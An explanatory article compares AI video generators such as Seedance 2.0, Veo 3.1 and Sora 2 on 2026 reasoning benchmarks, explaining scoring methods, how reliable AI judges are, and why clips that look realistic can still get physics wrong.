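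Voters in blind comparisons don't see prices, so a low price can't directly win a model votes. It can attract users, whose money and feedback help develop the next model. According to SGGP, Kling earned about $118 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and had over 100 million users by June. Voters ranked it well below Seedance and HappyHorse at the time.

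## Tests of whether videos obey physics and logic

A reasoning benchmark is a set of tasks in which a judge checks whether what happens in a generated video is correct, not how good it looks. Two benchmarks from 2026 include Seedance 2.0, Sora 2 and a version of Veo 3.1. Seedance came first in both, as it did in the HKU study, but it scored only 40 and 51 out of 100. Veo did better than Sora in one benchmark and worse in the other.

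### How a clip can look right and be wrong

Suppose a video with 24 frames per second shows an apple dropping from a branch 1.92 metres above the grass. Gravity makes the apple speed up, so it falls ½gt² in t seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. It lands at frame 15. In a generated clip, the apple also lands at frame 15 but falls at a steady speed.

| Frame | Distance fallen in reality | Distance fallen in the clip |
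|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 3 | 8 cm | 38 cm |
| 6 | 31 cm | 77 cm |
| 9 | 69 cm | 115 cm |
| 12 | 123 cm | 153 cm |
| 15 | 192 cm | 192 cm |

Any one of these frames could pass as a photograph of a falling apple, but the distances the apple moves between them are wrong. A real apple covers 8 cm in the first three frames and 69 cm in the last three, while the generated one covers 38 cm each time. The fall lasts about 0.6 seconds, so many viewers would miss the error or sense only that something was slightly off. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists a linear path in place of a parabolic one among the errors that standard quality measures overlook. For an apple falling straight down, the parabola is the graph of its height over time.

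*HumanScore* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Stanford and Peking University, uses software to reconstruct a moving skeleton from each clip of a person. The software checks whether the bones keep the same length, the joints stay within their normal range and the limbs move at plausible speeds. Across 13 video models, clips that looked convincing still contained jitter, impossible poses and drifting movement. Because the reconstruction is imperfect, the researchers allow a margin of error before they count a violation.

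### How a benchmark checks what happened

A test of correctness needs a task with a known outcome. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, include a maze with a toy car in it. The video model receives a realistic picture of the maze from above and an instruction to drive the car along the corridors to a red square. An AI judge then gives the clip two marks:

- **Completeness** is 0 if the car stays still or goes the wrong way, 0.5 if it drives correctly through part of the maze, and 1 if it reaches the square properly.
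- **Rule-following** covers five rules, such as leaving the maze unchanged and never passing through a wall. A rule broken x times earns 1/(x + 1), and the mark is the average over the five rules.

The final score is the two marks multiplied together. A car that stays in the corridors but stops short of the square gets 0.5 for completeness. It has broken only the rule about finishing on the square, so its rule-following mark is (4 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9 and its final score is 0.45. A car that never moves scores 0, even if the maze stays intact.

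A model that got partway through every task and broke almost no rules could score nearly 50 out of 100 without finishing any of them, so an average of 51 doesn't mean that a model solved 51% of the tasks. He and colleagues also calculate a stricter success rate, which counts only clips with full marks on both measures.

Wu and colleagues use questions instead. Each of their cases has five to seven, about what is visible at the start or end, the order of events, fine details, and causes. One AI model looks at four frames per second of the clip and answers from what it can see. Another compares each answer with a prepared one and marks it right or wrong. The score is

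score = A^0.8 × D^0.2

where A is the share of all questions answered correctly and D is the share for questions about order and cause. The second term lowers the score of a clip that has the right objects in it but the wrong events. If a model gets 40% of both the static and the dynamic questions right, it scores 40. If it gets 60% of the static ones and 20% of the dynamic ones, A is still 40%, assuming equal numbers of each, but the score falls to about 35.

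### WorldReasonBench

WorldReasonBench has 436 cases, each with a starting picture and a prompt that usually leaves the model to work out the outcome. In one, a person quickly pulls a tablecloth away. In another, a man notices that a woman has dropped her wallet. Other cases involve moving a magnet in an experiment or answering questions about a chart.

Wu and colleagues tested five commercial and six open models and compared them on a shared set of 80 cases. They used Veo 3.1 Fast rather than the full Veo 3.1, and Sora 2 rather than Sora 2 Pro. The Sora scores below are for 8-second clips.

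| Area | Seedance 2.0 | Veo 3.1 Fast | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 43.2 | 55.0 | 36.9 |
| People and their actions | 35.9 | 35.1 | 44.7 |
| Logic | 31.7 | 25.7 | 25.9 |
| Charts, text and processes | 47.6 | 28.6 | 37.3 |
| Overall | 39.8 | 35.3 | 34.3 |
| 95% interval for overall score | 34.2–45.6 | 29.3–41.2 | 28.5–39.8 |

The intervals overlap considerably. When the team redrew the 80 cases at random 2,000 times, Seedance came first in 89% of the draws. This makes it the likely leader but falls short of the usual 95% standard. Veo and Sora are effectively tied. The scores for single areas are even less certain. Sora's lead on people and their actions rests on nine cases, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

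Logic was the hardest area for all five commercial models. Its tasks include solving an equation on screen, drawing one line that divides five circles equally, and continuing a chemistry experiment. Low logic scores matter more to someone making a science lesson than to a drama studio.

Failures also occurred in more ordinary scenes. The Decoder describes a Veo clip in which a double row of dominoes falls implausibly, and a Seedance clip that animates the wrong mechanism in a gripper robot.

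A model can fail because it doesn't work out what should happen, or because it can't depict it in the video. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these causes by adding hints to the prompt that describe the change step by step. The hints raised Sora 2's share of correct answers from 35% to 45%, so working out the outcome was probably part of the difficulty. Most answers were still wrong, even though the prompt had supplied much of the reasoning.

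### VGI-Bench

VGI-Bench has 27 tasks and 810 problems, at three levels of difficulty. Besides mazes, the tasks include packing a bag, untying a knot and folding a flat set of tiles into a solid shape. He and colleagues kept a task only if at least one leading model succeeded and at least one failed on a sample of its easiest problems. The scores therefore describe performance near the limit of current models, and easier tasks would have raised every score.

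The team ran half of the problems to save money. The results cover the three models, including the versions listed as Veo 3.1 and Sora 2.

| Area | Seedance 2.0 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and arranging objects | 60.8 | 45.9 | 43.9 |
| Changes over time | 45.3 | 22.3 | 34.8 |
| Puzzles with rules | 44.6 | 22.4 | 29.5 |
| Handling objects | 56.0 | 42.5 | 40.8 |
| Overall | 51.0 | 32.0 | 36.7 |

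Seedance leads in every row, by much more than in WorldReasonBench. Veo was slightly ahead of Sora on arranging and handling objects but well behind on puzzles and changes over time. Two other Chinese models, MiniMax's H3 with 44.4 and Kling 3.0 with 44.0, came between Seedance and Sora. H3 beat Seedance on puzzles, 50.6 to 44.6.

He and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds. Some clips violate physics, as when someone tilts a laptop and the cup on its lid stays where it is. In others the movement is plausible but breaks a rule of the task, as when a car leaves its own coloured track. Models also fail to keep objects consistent, and in one maze a second car appears partway through.

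The way diffusion works may be part of the explanation. He and colleagues looked at partly finished clips from four open models as the models removed noise over 40 steps. Once a solution was recognisable, it rarely improved. Between any two of the checkpoints they examined, a wrong solution became right less than 1% of the time, while up to 25% of the clips changed from one wrong solution to another. If the car's route is wrong early on, the later steps mostly sharpen the picture without correcting the route. The team didn't examine Seedance, Veo or Sora in this way, so the explanation is plausible but untested for them.

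He and colleagues found that describing the full solution in the prompt helped only a little. Some commercial models improved, but they still often failed to show the whole solution. A studio therefore can't rely on a more detailed script to fix a scene with a complicated sequence of actions.

### Science tasks and a test with ByteDance co-authors

*Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests video models' scientific knowledge with 1,253 tasks in 60 subjects, from astrophysics to public policy. An expert wrote each prompt, which describes the starting conditions but not the result, so the model has to use scientific knowledge to produce the result. The expert also wrote a guide to what should happen and a scale from 1 to 5 for scoring the video.

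The team tested 16 models, but ran the commercial ones on only 150 tasks because of the cost. All the models scored similarly on an automatic measure of picture quality, but their scores for following the prompt and for scientific correctness varied widely. Commercial models did much better than open ones on both. The automatic measure of picture quality is therefore a poor guide to which model will get the science right.

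*How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Seedance 2.0, Veo 3.1 Fast and Sora 2, among others. Its benchmark has more than 1,000 examples in 47 categories and uses text, pictures, sound and video as inputs. Even the leading models succeeded less than 25% of the time on tasks that depend on logic, and almost never on interactive tasks. In one interactive task, the video model plays a teacher asking a pupil the colour of a red toy car. If the pupil answers "blue", the next clip should gently correct the pupil. If the pupil then answers "red", the following clip should offer praise.

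Several members of the team work for ByteDance, and two of the three joint first authors did the work as ByteDance interns. The team also used Seedance 2.0 to make the source videos, and ByteDance's language models to help write the tasks and judge the results. Seedance might be better at continuing footage it generated itself, so this benchmark is weak evidence for ranking it against Veo or Sora. The low success rates are more credible, because they reflect poorly on ByteDance's own product.

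### How often automatic judges are wrong

People are slow and expensive judges, so all of these reasoning benchmarks rely heavily on AI judges. VGI-Bench uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In a test by He and colleagues, its preferences between pairs of clips matched people's 73% of the time. With the same method, GPT-5-mini agreed with people 64% of the time, Qwen3.6-Plus 59% and Claude Haiku 4.5 48%.

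A judge that is wrong on a quarter of pairs can still rank models well. Each model made about 400 clips for VGI-Bench, and random mistakes tend to cancel out over that many. But a consistent mistake, such as always preferring a certain style, will favour the same model however many clips the judge sees. Gemini gave Veo the lowest score of the three models, which is some evidence against a bias towards another Google product.

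To check their question-based scores, Wu and colleagues had an AI judge compare clips directly, using eight frames from each clip regardless of its length, and found that the judge made a consistent mistake. It ranked Sora's 8-second and 12-second clips first and second, while human raters placed them fifth and sixth and put Seedance first. Eight frames from a longer clip cover more events but leave bigger gaps between frames, and the judge often counted the extra events as better reasoning. It also missed the smoother, more physically accurate motion that people liked in Seedance's clips.

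The same judge was much worse at comparing videos with similar scores. It agreed with people on 89% of pairs whose scores were more than 1.5 points apart on a five-point scale, but on only 48% of pairs whose scores were within half a point. Leading models produce many such close pairs, so the judge is least reliable at the top of the ranking, which interests buyers most.

The question-based scores matched the human ranking better, with a rank correlation of 0.955 across 11 entries. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve because commercial models beat open ones by a wide margin on both measures. Among the six commercial entries alone, the correlation was about 0.83, which is still good but based on very few models.

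The questions can be faulty too, since an AI model wrote them. Two people checked about 300 and rejected 7.8%, usually because the prepared answer was ambiguous or another answer was equally reasonable. The rejection rate was highest, at 11.4%, for charts, text and processes. The team rewrote or removed the faulty questions it found but checked only a sample.

### Unequal clips and different versions

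Seedance 2.0 can generate clips of up to 15 seconds, while Veo 3.1's are usually limited to eight, so Seedance has an advantage on a task that takes 10 seconds. He and colleagues limited this problem by choosing tasks that fit into about 5 to 10 seconds, but the longest could still be too long for an 8-second clip. This may be one reason for Veo's low puzzle scores, which fell from 31.8 on the easy problems to 13.5 on the hard ones. It can't be the whole reason, because Veo already trailed Seedance by 15 points on the easy problems.

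Longer clips can also lower a model's score. VGI-Bench counts every violation in a clip, so if a car passes through a wall once every five seconds, a 5-second clip gets 1/2 for that rule and a 15-second clip gets 1/4. In WorldReasonBench, Sora scored 32.4 with 12-second clips and 34.3 with 8-second clips. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the longer clips gave Sora no large advantage.

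Comparisons with the HKU study are less exact because some model versions differ. WorldReasonBench used Veo 3.1 Fast, which may be weaker than the full model. Both benchmarks used the ordinary Sora 2, and a low score for it doesn't show how Sora 2 Pro would have done.

These tasks also test little of what longer stories require, because most of them follow a single event. A micro-drama needs several shots with the same people and places. *MSBench* (2026) tests this by checking the number of shots, the timing of the cuts and the consistency between shots. FilmBench assesses cinematic language using shot lists taken from films, but it doesn't directly measure when the shots change.

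### Comparison with the Hong Kong ranking

The table shows the reasoning results beside the HKU visual scores. Each row has its own scale, so only the order within a row is comparable.

| Test | Seedance 2.0 | Veo | Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKU visual score, out of 5 | 3.84 | 3.47 (3.1) | 3.27 (2 Pro) |
| WorldReasonBench, questions | 39.8 | 35.3 (3.1 Fast) | 34.3 (2) |
| WorldReasonBench, human Elo rating | 1471 | 1253 (3.1 Fast) | 1118 (2) |
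| VGI-Bench | 51.0 | 32.0 (3.1) | 36.7 (2) |

Seedance is first in every row. This supports the HKU result, because WorldReasonBench and VGI-Bench use different tasks from the HKU study and judge the clips by different criteria. The order of Veo and Sora changes from test to test, as it did between the HKU study and ByteDance's own evaluation.

### Whether looking physical means being correct

Physical realism was one of the HKU study's criteria, but a high mark for it is not the same as passing a physics task, because a person who marks realism usually has no prepared answer to compare the clip with. In *Sci-VBench*, Zhang and colleagues found that non-experts could judge picture quality without help but were less reliable on scientific correctness. They asked non-experts to score clips that experts had already scored. For scientific correctness, the correlation between the two groups was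 0.68 when the non-experts saw only the prompt and the clip, and 0.83 when they also had the expert's guide. For picture quality, the guide raised the correlation only from 0.83 to 0.85.

WorldReasonBench allows a more direct comparison, because 15 trained people also scored clips for reasoning and for looks. The human scores below are equally weighted averages of the four areas.

| Measure | Seedance 2.0 | Veo 3.1 Fast | Sora 2 |
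|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 41.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Human mark for reasoning, out of 5 | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.67 |
| Human mark for looks, out of 5 | 4.03 | 3.48 | 2.71 |

Veo and Sora scored almost the same on the questions, but people rated Veo's reasoning much higher. On charts, text and processes, Sora led by about nine points on the questions, while people gave Veo 3.21 for reasoning and Sora 1.96.

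One explanation is the halo effect, in which viewers gave Sora lower marks for reasoning because of how its videos looked. Wu and colleagues note that human raters tend to give related marks on all three of their criteria, including consistency over time. But the AI judge may also have missed errors that people saw, especially in charts, where AI judges agreed with people least often. The two methods also used different selections of cases. The results don't establish which method was more accurate, but they show that viewers' marks and a test with prepared answers can lead to quite different assessments of the same model.

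A clip can also look physically realistic but fail its task. For example, a clip of a car that moves realistically through a maze but stops at a dead end would deserve a high mark for physical realism and a low one for solving the maze.

Viewers notice some physical errors. In ByteDance's technical report, Seedance 2.0 averaged 3.35 out of 5 for motion when it animated a starting picture. On prompts about physical laws, it scored 3.33 for natural phenomena and 3.14 for specialist ones, and it did worst on everyday reactions. HKU's score for physical realism probably reflects obvious mistakes, such as a glass that drifts to the floor, but misses many cases where the movement looks natural and the outcome is wrong.
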